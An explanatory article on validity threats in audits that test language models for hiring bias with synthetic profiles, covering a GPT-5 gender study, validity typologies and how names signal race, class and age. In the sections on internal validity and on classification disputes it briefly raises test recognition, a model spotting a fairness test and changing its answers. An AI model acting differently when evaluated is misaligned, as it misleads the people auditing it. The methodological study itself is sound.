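# Validity threats in audits of language models that use synthetic profiles

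## Testing a language model with invented job-seekers

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Employers and job-seekers now use these models to screen applications, describe candidates and suggest careers, and the models' training text is full of human stereotypes. Researchers therefore test them for bias. A common test is an audit, in which researchers give a model chosen inputs and infer from its outputs how it treats different groups. The inputs are often synthetic profiles, which are invented descriptions of people that the researchers write or assemble and present to the model as real.

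The results matter outside universities. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). But an audit's conclusion can be wrong for different reasons, and methodologists call each of these a validity threat.

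A researcher starts with a base profile, a description that gives no sign of membership in the group being studied, such as an Italian graduate aged 34 with senior experience in technical work. The researcher then adds a cue, the part of the profile that signals the group, such as the line "Gender: Female", a first name or a pronoun. Changing only the cue produces two versions of the same person. Each version goes into a prompt, the full text that the model receives, together with an instruction such as to suggest a suitable job. One submission of one prompt to one model is a run. From the model's answer, the researcher records an outcome, which may be a job title, an adjective, a score, a salary or a yes-or-no decision.

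Since the two versions differ only in the cue, a difference in their outcomes should come from the cue. But a model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can return "organized" in one run and "reliable" in the next, and a difference between one woman and one man may be due to chance. Researchers therefore submit each prompt several times. They also build many base profiles, so that the result does not depend on one unusual combination of age and work history. They then compare all the outcomes for one group with all the outcomes for the other.

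### From employers to language models

The design comes from the correspondence audit, an experiment that sends out matched applications differing only in a sign of group membership and compares the responses. British researchers published such tests as early as 1970. In the most famous one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They gave half of the résumés, at random, distinctively White names and the other half distinctively African-American names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 per cent of those with African-American names. Invented résumés avoid two problems with earlier studies that sent trained actors to interviews, in which the actors never matched in every respect and knew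 what the study was for. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Women and men did equally well on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Gao and colleagues kept the paired applications but replaced the employer with a language model. They showed each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidates for real American job postings and told it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. That makes more than 670,000 decisions for the comparison of Black and White names alone, far more than a field experiment can collect. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent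 employers 36,880 applications over 2016 and 2017. The number of new vacancies each week was the main limit on Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and a model audit has no such limit.

Testing a model also allows exact repetition. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they sent different résumés, varied the fonts and layouts, and relied on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the two candidates in a pair differ only in name, and even their grade averages are the same. Researchers can also give a model the same prompt as often as they like. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring audit covering 76 occupations, ran every variant of every prompt 20 times, for a total of 121,600 runs per model.

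Unlike the 2004 experiment, the model audit involves no real vacancy. The 2004 experiment recorded voicemail messages from real employers who wanted to interview someone. Callbacks were already an imperfect measure because, as Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, a callback is not a job offer. When a model answers "yes" to an invented candidate, no employer acts on the answer. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) says that moving from employers to language models "only changes the artifact being audited". That is right about the logic of the comparison, but it understates the change in the outcome, which used to be an employer's decision and is now an answer to a question the researchers wrote.

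### Twenty-four Italian graduates and GPT-5

In a small study from the Politecnico di Torino, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, an OpenAI model, suggests different jobs to women and men, and whether it describes the two groups in different words. The experiment also forms the first half of Ullasci's master's thesis, *Gender Bias in Generative AI* (2025), which includes much that the article leaves out.

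The team used the ordinary ChatGPT web page with its default settings in August and September 2025. They wrote 24 synthetic profiles, 12 of women and 12 of men, each with six short entries.

| Entry in the profile | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female or Male |
| Age | An exact age between 21 and 34 |
| Educational level | Graduated (the same for everyone) |
| Nationality | Italian (the same for everyone) |
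| Field of experience | Cognitive, Socio-Relational or Technical |
| Work experience level | Junior (up to 5 years) or Senior (more than 5) |

The gender entry is the cue. The team condensed an international classification of occupations into three fields of experience. "Cognitive" covers managers and professionals, "Socio-Relational" covers technicians, clerks, and service and sales workers, and "Technical" covers farm, craft, machine and elementary work. The prompt contained only the label, not the occupations it covers.

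Two genders, three fields and two levels of experience make 12 combinations, each with two profiles. According to the thesis, one profile has an age between 21 and 27 and the other between 28 and 35. Counting age band as a factor gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations with one profile each. The study therefore has 12 base profiles, each in a female and a male version. The two versions match closely, but the team had a language model pick the exact ages within each band, and in three of the 12 pairs the man is a year older than the woman.

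Every prompt began by telling the model that it was "an expert career advisor" and asked it to analyse the profile and suggest an ideal job. The reply had to give, in a fixed format, a job title, an industry and three adjectives that could describe the person. For a 21-year-old woman with junior experience in the cognitive field, one reply proposed junior UX researcher (someone who studies how people use software) in the technology industry, with the adjectives "analytical", "empathetic" and "curious". The team submitted each of the 24 prompts three times, which produced 72 replies and 216 adjectives, half of them for women and half for men. The same researchers reported the experiment again in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), where they explain that they ran each prompt three times to allow for variation in the model's output. The prompt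 in that second paper does not ask for an industry and words the task slightly differently, so anyone repeating the study has to choose between the two versions.

The replies were hard to count because they were free text, with 19 different job titles and over 30 different adjectives, many of which appeared only once or twice. One researcher therefore sorted them by open coding, which means drawing categories from the text itself instead of fixing them in advance, and the others checked the result until all agreed. This produced five categories for each output. The thesis gives the full counts, and the team has published its spreadsheet of profiles, replies and calculations as *2WFSS25-Gender-Bias-in-Generative-AI-assisted-Recruitment-Processes* (2026).

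| Output | Category | Women's profiles | Men's profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Commercial & Sales | 7 | 11 |
| Job | Product, Data & Research | 12 | 12 |
| Job | HR & People Operations | 5 | 1 |
| Job | Operations, Technical & Manufacturing | 3 | 6 |
| Job | Quality & Production Control | 9 | 6 |
| Industry | Technology | 7 | 5 |
| Industry | Consulting & Strategy | 5 | 8 |
| Industry | Human Resources | 5 | 1 |
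| Industry | Commercial & Sales | 7 | 10 |
| Industry | Manufacturing & Industrial | 12 | 12 |
| Adjective | Strategic & Rational | 30 | 25 |
| Adjective | Relational & Emotional | 27 | 11 |
| Adjective | Leadership & Influence | 13 | 25 |
| Adjective | Organizational & Methodical | 17 | 10 |
| Adjective | Practical & Reliability | 21 | 37 |

The March 2026 article presents these figures as numbers of candidates, but they count adjectives and replies. It reports "27 female vs. 11 male candidates" under relational and emotional traits, although the study had only 12 women. Those figures count adjectives, and one profile could contribute up to nine over its three runs. The mistake is easier to miss in the job figures, where "12 female and 12 male candidates" in product, data and research jobs sounds like everyone in the study but means 12 of the 36 replies for each gender. In the later paper,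 Ullasci and colleagues keep the wording but add the totals, 72 for replies and 216 for adjectives.

The team used a chi-square test to check whether such differences could be due to chance. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if gender made no difference. Each gender supplied the same number of adjectives, so each category should split evenly. The 38 relational and emotional adjectives should therefore split into 19 for women and 19 for men, but the actual split was 27 to 11. For each cell of the table, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. The two relational cells give 8²/19 each, about 6.7 together, and all ten adjective cells add up to 17.2. If gender had no influence and each adjective were independent of the rest, a total at least that large would occur about 18 times in 10,000. This probability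 is the p-value, here 0.00176, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

The p-values for jobs (0.27) and industries (0.38) were well above that threshold. Some of the counts follow a familiar gender pattern, most visibly in human resources, where five suggestions went to women's profiles and one to a man's. This difference appears in both the job and industry counts, but it is hardly two pieces of evidence, because a job in human resources is also counted in the human resources industry.

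Ullasci and colleagues conclude from the adjectives that the model tends to associate women with emotional and empathetic traits and men with strategic and analytical ones. The table fits the claim about women but not the one about men, because the category for strategic and rational words has 30 entries for women and 25 for men. Men's profiles drew more words about leadership and especially about practicality and reliability.

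Concluding from 216 adjectives that GPT-5 describes women and men differently requires several inferences. Ullasci and colleagues go further and question whether tools of this kind belong in recruitment at all, which also depends on several inferences. Any of these can fail while the others hold, and the team lists some of the weak points itself.

The claim about GPT-5 holds only if the word "Female" in a form represents gender as a model would meet it in practice, where an application may carry only a name. Two dozen profiles of six entries each must also represent real graduates looking for work. The five categories must capture a difference in how the replies portray people, and a different coder must be able to sort the words in much the same way. The gender entry must have caused that difference, rather than the men's slightly higher ages, a change to the model during those two months,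 or GPT-5 recognizing the prompt as a test of fairness. The difference must also be larger than variation between runs would produce by itself. For the jobs, the p-value of 0.27 may mean that gender had no effect or that 72 replies were too few to show one. Finally, the results must apply beyond the ChatGPT web page in the late summer of 2025 and one prompt about Italian graduates under 35.

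## Four kinds of validity and the survey by Feldt and Magazinius

Methodologists group the ways such inferences can fail under four kinds of validity. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a chapter of a textbook on experiments, defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference and distinguishes the four kinds by what the inference is about. This gives four questions to ask about the audit of GPT-5.

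| Kind | What has to hold | Question for the audit of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion validity | The data and the statistical test support the claim that a difference exists or does not. | Do the adjectives for women and men differ by more than chance would produce? |
| Internal validity | The factor that the researchers varied caused the observed difference. | Did the gender entry cause the difference, or did something else? |
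| Construct validity | The things manipulated and measured stand for the concepts named in the claim. | Does the line "Gender: Female" stand for gender, and do the adjective categories stand for stereotypes? |
| External validity | The finding holds for people, models, prompts, settings and times beyond those tested. | Would another model, another prompt or an older applicant give the same result? |

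Conclusion validity, which Shadish and colleagues call statistical conclusion validity, concerns the correlation between a treatment and an outcome. The treatment is whatever the researchers vary, which in an audit is the cue. Conclusion validity applies to claims that a difference exists, claims about its size, and claims that there is no difference.

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the correlation, and only for the variables "as those variables were manipulated or measured". If replacing "Female" with "Male" reliably changes the adjectives and nothing else differs between the prompts, the audit has established that one line of text affects GPT-5's answers on the ChatGPT web page. This doesn't establish whether that line represents gender or whether the effect would appear anywhere else.

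Construct validity concerns the inference from the particulars of a study to the general concepts they represent. Those particulars include the people and the setting as well as the cue and the outcome, so whether short invented profiles represent Italian graduates is also a question of construct validity. External validity concerns whether the effect holds when the people, settings, treatments or measurements change.

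### From Campbell to software engineering

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957. He later suggested that the randomized experiments then in fashion had given students the impression that random assignment dealt with every threat to validity, and that he had named external validity to draw attention to the threats that remain. A model audit can easily give the same impression, because two prompts can match in every word except the cue. Exact matching rules out many rival causes, but it does not ensure that the statistics are sound, that the cue means what the researcher intends, or that the result holds in other settings.

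In 1963, Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* examined 16 experimental designs against 12 common threats to internal and external validity. Cook and Campbell added conclusion validity and construct validity in 1979. They applied construct validity mainly to treatments and outcomes, and left people and settings mostly to external validity. In 2002, Shadish and colleagues widened construct and external validity so that each covers people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Two research teams can therefore classify the same doubt about synthetic graduate profiles under different kinds of validity, each following an authoritative textbook.

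The lists of individual threats also grew. Campbell named 12 in 1957, Cook and Campbell named 33, and the 2002 textbook has 37, according to The Incidental Economist's blog post *Methods*.

Software engineers adopted the 1979 version. According to Cruzes and ben Othmane's *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, Wohlin and colleagues used Cook and Campbell's four categories in their textbook *Experimentation in Software Engineering* and modelled their own list of threats on Cook and Campbell's.

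Ullasci and colleagues sort the weak points of their audit by "the classification provided by Feldt et al.", a reference to *Validity threats in empirical software engineering research* (Feldt and Magazinius, 2010). Feldt and Magazinius, who did not invent the classification, surveyed the existing advice on validity and then reviewed 43 papers from a 2009 conference on empirical software engineering to see which threats the papers named and what their authors had done about them.

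*Threats to Validity in Software Engineering* (Lago, Runeson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of the 43 papers Feldt and Magazinius reviewed contained no validity analysis, which they called "an alarmingly high figure". The papers also failed to use established terms. As a remedy, Feldt and Magazinius proposed basing the analysis on a general model of the research process. Cruzes and ben Othmane take their definition of a validity threat from Feldt and Magazinius, and also cite them for the complaint that researchers often consider limitations only after the work is over, when it is too late to improve the study.

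Feldt and Magazinius noted that earlier advice dealt mainly with quantitative research, especially experiments. The best-known criteria for qualitative research come from Lincoln and Guba, who proposed credibility, transferability, dependability and confirmability in 1985. Those criteria apply to the one qualitative step in the audit of GPT-5, the open coding of job titles and adjectives. Confirmability, for example, requires that findings reflect the material and not the researcher's perspective. To achieve it, Lincoln and Guba mainly recommend keeping raw data and notes that an outsider can examine. The published spreadsheet from the GPT-5 audit partly serves that purpose.

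### The threats that two research teams named

In *Once Upon a Team*, a second bias study from software engineering, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer's country and pronouns affected how language models picked teams and assigned tasks. They gave three models groups of ten developers and told each model to pick a team of six and assign every member a task. They ran each of 100 groups ten times per model, which produced 3,000 decisions. Unlike the Italian graduates, the developers were real people with public profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

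| Kind | Ullasci and colleagues | Parziale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The 24 profiles may not capture the complexity of real job-seekers; open coding is subjective; gender has only two values | Biography length, education and experience only approximate a developer's competence |
| Internal | OpenAI may update the model; answers vary between runs | Other features of the biographies may explain the result; answers vary between runs |
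| External | Only Italian graduates under 35; one model; one prompting strategy | GitHub users may not represent all developers; the result depends on the choice of models |
| Conclusion | None | Many comparisons raise the risk of false positives; some categories contain few cases |

The difference is partly due to the designs. A Nigerian developer and a British one differ in many ways besides country, so Parziale and colleagues had to measure seniority, education, the tools people mentioned and other features, and control for them statistically. The matched pairs of graduates avoid most of that problem.

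That justification does not apply to the empty cell. Ullasci and colleagues ran three significance tests, and their argument depends entirely on the one significant result. Parziale and colleagues tested far more differences and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests rises. Ullasci and colleagues' result for adjectives would easily survive that correction, since multiplying its p-value by three gives only about 0.005.

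Leaving out conclusion validity did more harm to the findings on jobs and industries. The article's results table has "Accept" beside the hypothesis that gender has no impact on the suggested job, but a non-significant result cannot establish that. The team calls its sample small, but mainly to explain why it excluded non-binary people, and never as a reason the tests might have missed an effect.

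Small categories caused problems in the other study. Parziale and colleagues estimated how much more likely developers with they/them pronouns were to get a task from a group of just three software tasks, relative to a reference category and to developers with he/him pronouns. The ratio was 48 for one model, but 0.86 and 4.4 for the other two. An estimate that varies this much is probably based on very few people.

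### A threat belongs to a claim

In the early days of psychology, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle signals from the people around him, who unwittingly showed him when to start and stop. The demonstrations supported the claim that Hans could tap the right number in front of people who expected it, but not the claim that he could calculate.

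Shadish and colleagues open their chapter with this case and conclude that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. Even a randomized experiment can lead to a false conclusion if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if the study has too few participants to detect the effect. The category of a threat therefore depends on which conclusion it could make false.

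For example, Ullasci and colleagues list "only 24 profiles" under construct validity, which is right for some claims.

The first example is the claim that GPT-5 suggests the same jobs to women and men. The threat here is to conclusion validity, because 24 profiles and 72 replies may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. More profiles would reduce this threat.

If the claim is instead that GPT-5 describes young Italian graduates differently according to gender, the profiles have to represent such graduates, and six short entries may leave out too much to do so. More profiles of the same form would hardly help. With 14 possible ages, three fields and two levels of experience, the form allows only 84 base profiles, or 168 with gender, and none of them mentions a degree subject or a previous employer. The remedy for this threat to construct validity is to make the profiles more detailed.

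A claim about applicants in general depends on external validity. All 24 profiles describe graduates under 35, so they provide no evidence about a 50-year-old or someone who left school at 16, however well they represent the people they were meant to represent. Auditors would have to add profiles of a wider range of people to support the general claim.

The small number of profiles hardly affects internal validity, because almost every woman's profile has a matching man's profile. If the team had written 12 profiles of women and 12 of men without matching them, the small number would have threatened internal validity too, since two groups of 12 can easily differ in age or experience.

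### Sorting a threat

The following steps put most threats in the right place.

1. Write out the claim in full, with the groups, the outcome, the model and the people it covers.
2. Describe how the claim could be false even if the researchers recorded everything correctly.
3. Ask four questions about that description:
   - Could the difference, or the lack of one, come from chance or from an unsuitable test? If so, the threat is to conclusion validity.
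   - Could something other than the cue have produced the difference? That is internal validity.
   - Could the cue, the profiles or the outcome stand for something other than what the claim names? That is construct validity.
   - Could the effect be absent for people, models, prompts, settings or times that the researchers did not test? That is external validity.
4. If more than one answer is yes, write a separate threat for each, because each will need its own remedy.

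Variation between runs is a good test case because both teams in the table classified it as a threat to internal validity. Random variation in a model's answers makes a real difference between women's and men's profiles harder to distinguish from chance, which threatens conclusion validity. It affects both groups alike, so it is not a rival cause of the difference. The variation would threaten internal validity if it coincided with gender, as could have happened if the Italian team had submitted the women's profiles in August and the men's in September, and the model had changed in between.

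A model update can also threaten external validity. If OpenAI has changed GPT-5 since September 2025, a claim about how the model behaves today needs new data, although a claim about how it behaved that summer is unaffected. Using only two genders doesn't weaken a claim about women and men, but it threatens construct validity when the claim is about "gender", and external validity when someone extends the finding to non-binary applicants.

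### Disputes over the boundaries

Researchers disagree most about how much construct validity should cover. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) want to limit it to how adequately researchers define a concept and how well their indicators, meaning what they actually measure, represent it. The threats are then a poor definition, indicators that leave out part of the concept, and indicators that systematically misrepresent it.

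Sjøberg and Bergersen read the passages on construct validity in 83 articles about experiments with people, all from leading software engineering journals, and divided these passages into 310 segments. About three-fifths of the segments dealt with something else, most often internal validity. The two researchers judged the segments together, without independent readings to compare, and used a minimal definition of construct validity that they admit not everyone accepts. A broader definition would make fewer segments irrelevant, but it would not explain why 24 of the 36 articles that defined construct validity were inconsistent with their own definitions.

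The dispute affects how auditors should classify test recognition, in which a model identifies a prompt as a test of fairness and may change its answers. People in an experiment sometimes guess its purpose and adjust their answers in a similar way, which methodologists call hypothesis guessing. Cook and Campbell put hypothesis guessing under construct validity in 1979, as do Cruzes and ben Othmane. Sjøberg and Bergersen count it as a threat to internal validity because it disturbs the link between cause and effect without changing how anyone measures the concept.

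Feldt and Magazinius place doubts about a population under construct validity only if the research questions or hypotheses include that population as a concept. The research questions of Ullasci and colleagues mention job-seekers but neither their age nor their nationality, so by this rule the doubt about whether the profiles represent young Italian graduates would move from construct to external validity. Ullasci and colleagues list their use of a single prompting strategy under external validity, but it could also be classed as a construct threat. The list by Cruzes and ben Othmane includes a construct threat called mono-operation bias, which covers studies with only one version of the treatment.

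Such disagreements rarely change the remedy. An auditor who suspects that a model has recognized the test should disguise it, whichever category the threat falls under. The categories are most useful for reminding researchers of threats to consider. With a heading for conclusion validity, the Italian team might have reconsidered the word "Accept". Shadish and colleagues warn against expecting more from the categories, quoting another methodologist's remark that a typology "does not substitute for critical analysis of the particular case".

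Researchers find it harder to agree on priorities, because reducing one threat can enlarge another. Shadish and colleagues point out that a more varied group of participants improves external validity but makes an effect harder to detect, and that a standardized treatment is easier to interpret but less like ordinary practice. The audit of GPT-5 used identical six-line forms, which allow a clean comparison but resemble few real applications. The GitHub study used real biographies, which introduced many possible confounders. Software engineers have not agreed on whether to favor internal or external validity. *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues, 2025) revisits the question and cites a 2015 survey that found strong and often opposing opinions.

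### What researchers leave out

Lago and colleagues examined 91 papers that had won distinguished paper awards at the main software engineering conference between 2014 and 2023. Twenty papers discussed the threats to their own study in depth, 51 did so shallowly, mostly with general remarks that would fit any study of the same type, and 20 did not discuss threats at all. One member of the team rated each paper, after the team had tried the method together on three papers, and borderline cases were discussed. The line between shallow and deep therefore depends partly on personal judgement. It is easier to establish that a paper does not discuss threats at all. The share of such papers, 22 per cent, is close to the fifth that Feldt and Magazinius found in the papers from 2009, although the conferences differ. In a survey of papers from 2011 to 2013, cited by Cruzes and ben Othmane, only 54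 per cent discussed threats in some way.

The audit of GPT-5 omits conclusion validity, which is also the kind that papers most often omit. Among the 91 award-winning papers, 34 discussed internal validity, 29 external validity and 19 construct validity, but only four discussed conclusion validity. Some of the papers may have had no statistical tests, but more than half reported a laboratory experiment. Only two of the 91 cited a checklist or guideline for their threats, so Ullasci and colleagues did better than nearly all of them by naming a source, even though they credited it with too much. Lago and colleagues suspect that researchers have little reason to be thorough, because admitting weaknesses gives reviewers grounds to reject the paper.

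Using language models in research creates new threats to validity, and researchers often don't report these either. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026), which Feldt co-authored, examined 69 research tasks that software engineers had carried out with a language model. For 30 of these tasks, the researchers had reported at least one threat arising from the model. Gomes and colleagues collected 33 such threats and assigned 16 to construct validity, eight to internal validity, six to conclusion validity and one to external validity. They assigned the remaining two to categories specific to literature reviews.

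These figures reflect what researchers thought worth reporting, and may be a poor guide to which threats are most serious. Only one threat to external validity was reported, and Gomes and colleagues suspect that researchers overlooked others, since many of the studies relied on one particular model and version. Ten of the 16 threats to construct validity concern models that put items into the wrong category, which anyone can spot by checking a sample of the labels.

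These proportions do not apply to audits, because an audit studies the model itself. In most of the tasks that Gomes and colleagues studied, researchers use the model as a tool to sort bug reports or screen articles, and biased labels distort the evidence. In an audit, researchers are looking for biased answers. Relying on one model therefore limits the audit's central claim, so external validity deserves far more attention than one threat in 33.

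Some audits use language models in both roles, as the Italian team did when it let a model pick the ages in its profiles.

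## Construct validity of the profile: what a name or gender label signals

The gender line in the audit of GPT-5 tests how the model responds to a stated category. Many applications have no such line, and the reader infers gender from a first name, a pronoun or a women's society among the activities. A model may respond differently to these cues than to a stated gender. How a model treats women is a broader question still, because women's applications can also differ from men's in wording and career history. Ullasci and colleagues' research questions refer to "the gender of the job-seeker", which could mean any of these, but the experiment tested only the stated category.

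### One candidate, four cues

An auditor who invents a 30-year-old engineer from Turin applying to an American company could mark her as a woman in at least four ways.

| Cue | Text in the profile | What else it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Gender: Female" | That gender matters to whoever wrote the prompt |
| First name | "Chiara" | Foreign origin, age, family background |
| Pronoun | "she/her" after a surname | That the applicant chose to list pronouns |
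| Membership | "Treasurer, Women in Engineering" | Experience of managing money, commitment to a cause |

Suppose a model scores a profile at 80 out of 100 without any cue, 80 with the label, 77 with the name, 79 with the pronoun and 83 with the membership. These results would be consistent if the model didn't adjust its score for an explicit label, favoured American-sounding names and counted the treasurer's post as a qualification. An auditor who tried only one cue would report no bias, a bias against women or a bias in their favour, depending on the cue.

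Such differences have been observed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites research on dialect in which models judged people more favourably when the prompt named their group than when the text only hinted at it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own résumés. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". An audit that changed only first names could have missed this.

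### What else a name carries

Most correspondence audits use names, and what a name signals depends on who reads it. Andrea is a man's name in Italy and usually a woman's in the United States. In a perception check, researchers measure this signal by showing names to people, asking which group each one suggests, and counting how often the answer matches the intended group.

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence audits that had signalled race through names. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. He then asked 7,881 Americans, recruited online, to type the race or ethnicity they associated with each of 20 names, or "none". Some saw only first names, while others saw the same names with surnames common among Black, White or Hispanic Americans.

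On average, respondents recognized Black first names as intended 75 per cent of the time. Adding a typically Black surname raised the figure to 82.5 per cent, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5 per cent. The mother's education mattered more. In New York's birth records, about 92 per cent of boys named DaQuan and 92 per cent of boys named Jabari have Black mothers, but 13 per cent of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, against 57 per cent of Jabaris'. Across all 80 Black names, the recognition rate was 92 per cent for the quarter with the least educated mothers and 60 per cent for the quarter with the most educated. An auditor who picks the most reliably recognized names will therefore tend to pick names associated with less education.

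Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, collected more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names. Respondents guessed each person's race, education, income and citizenship. No name signalled race perfectly. Respondents identified the intended race 93 per cent of the time for the best White name, Thomas Wagner, and 89 per cent of the time for the best Black name, Lakisha Jackson. They also thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be American citizens than people with White names. An audit that compares Hispanic and White names may therefore measure a model's response to presumed foreignness.

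Names also signal age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal an age, and that older-sounding names are much more likely to seem White than Black. Perceived age poorly matched the average birth year of people with the name, so birth records can't replace asking people how old a name sounds. Elder and Hayes (2023) gathered ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, and found that other associations vary widely even among names of the same race and gender.

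Stating the same education in every profile does not fully stop names from signaling social class. In an experiment in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022), respondents read that a named person had a high school diploma, a state school degree or an Ivy League degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names and the same education, although the Ivy League degree made the gap much smaller.

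Some researchers don't think that names' associations with class undermine the older audits. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from their names, and Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, used an audit to defend such names as signals of race. These findings are compatible with the survey evidence, since people may associate a name with a low income when asked and still ignore the association when they answer an application. But the surveys and audits both studied people, and language models may respond to associations that employers ignore.

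### When the reader misses the cue

A weak cue can hide discrimination. Suppose employers call back applicants they take to be Black 10 percentage points less often than White applicants, but only 60 per cent of employers recognize the name as intended. If the others treat the applicant as White, the audit will find a gap of 6 points. Gaddis suspects that weak cues help explain why one of three audits of American college credentials found no racial discrimination. That audit paired generic or White first names with Black surnames, but the three audits also differed in other ways.

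Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names from Elder and Hayes as the only racial cue. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The models may have treated the groups alike, or they may have associated some of the names only weakly with a racial group. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not measure these associations.

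Webster audited eight AI platforms with 18 names and asked every model to infer the gender and ethnicity behind each name. Every answer matched what he intended. In his view, this shows that the models recognized the cue, but population data are needed to show that the names really belong to those groups. Neither check separates race from class, so Webster interprets any effect of a name as a response to everything the name conveys.

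The simplest precaution is to use many names. With a single name for each group, an auditor cannot distinguish an effect of race from an effect of that name. Using many names averages out the peculiarities of each, but it does not remove anything that most names in a group share, such as an association with lower income.

### Two genders as a choice

A gender field avoids the ambiguity of names, but researchers still have to decide which values it can take. Ullasci and colleagues left out non-binary people because their sample was small. This was a weak reason, since a third group of the same size would have needed only 12 more profiles and 36 more replies.

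Choosing a cue for the third group is harder because few first names identify someone as non-binary. The label "Gender: Non-binary" states the category outright, while "they/them" only suggests it, because people who use those pronouns may describe their gender in other ways. Parziale and colleagues gave some developers they/them pronouns, so they tested how the models responded to the pronouns. To draw a conclusion about non-binary developers, one must also assume that the models treated the pronouns as a sign that a developer was non-binary.

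### Twelve versions of 2,484 résumés

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) put several cues into each profile, on the grounds that recruiters learn who an applicant is from more than a name. They started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection covering 24 occupational categories. They turned each résumé into 12 applications, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. They kept work history, education and skills the same across all 12.

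| Cue | Woman's version | Man's version |
|---|---|---|
| Name, honorific and pronouns | Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her) | Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him) |
| Opening adjective | sympathetic | strong |
| Leadership phrase | project director | business leader |
| Colleagues' description | caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic | strategic, independent, and driven |

The team drew the leadership phrases and the colleagues' descriptions from pools generated by a language model, and no human raters checked how feminine or masculine the wording seemed. Every version also had a clause about affiliations, which was the same for women and men within a group.

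Five models evaluated all the versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model was assigned two roles, a "regular recruiter" under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and a "senior HR expert" with more experience and some training in fairness. In each role, the model estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short rationale for the candidate. Keita and colleagues call each combination of model and role a panel, which makes ten panels.

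When instructed to use the entire profile, the models gave the man's version a higher mean salary estimate in all ten panels, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent of the women's mean, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The result also held within each of the six groups and under 48 ways of analysing the data. The fairness training in the senior role changed little and was associated with a significantly smaller gap in only one model, GPT-3.5, where the gap was $321 smaller.

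These results are strong evidence that the models responded to something in the profiles, but less clear evidence that they responded to gender. A recruiter could reasonably expect a "board committee chair", a phrase used only for men, to earn more than a "team lead", a phrase used only for women. The results for the six racial groups are also not independent confirmations, because the profiles for all six used the same pairs of adjectives and descriptions.

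When Keita and colleagues also told the models to estimate the salary "based on the name only", the gap grew in eight of the ten panels. But the prompt still contained the whole profile, and telling a model to consider the name may encourage it to rely on the name, so researchers have to change the profile's text to isolate a cue.

### Separating the name from the wording

In a follow-up with 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions, the team added versions that combined a man's name, honorific and pronouns with the wording for women, and the reverse. With all four combinations, they could estimate the effect of the name line with the wording held constant, and the effect of the wording with the name line held constant. The two effects add up to the gap between the original versions. The follow-up tested four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

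The table shows the percentage by which each change from the woman's to the man's version raised the estimated salary. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Role and model | Name, honorific and pronouns | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Regular, DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Regular, Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
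| Regular, Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| Senior, GPT-4o-mini | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Senior, DeepSeek | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Senior, Llama | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
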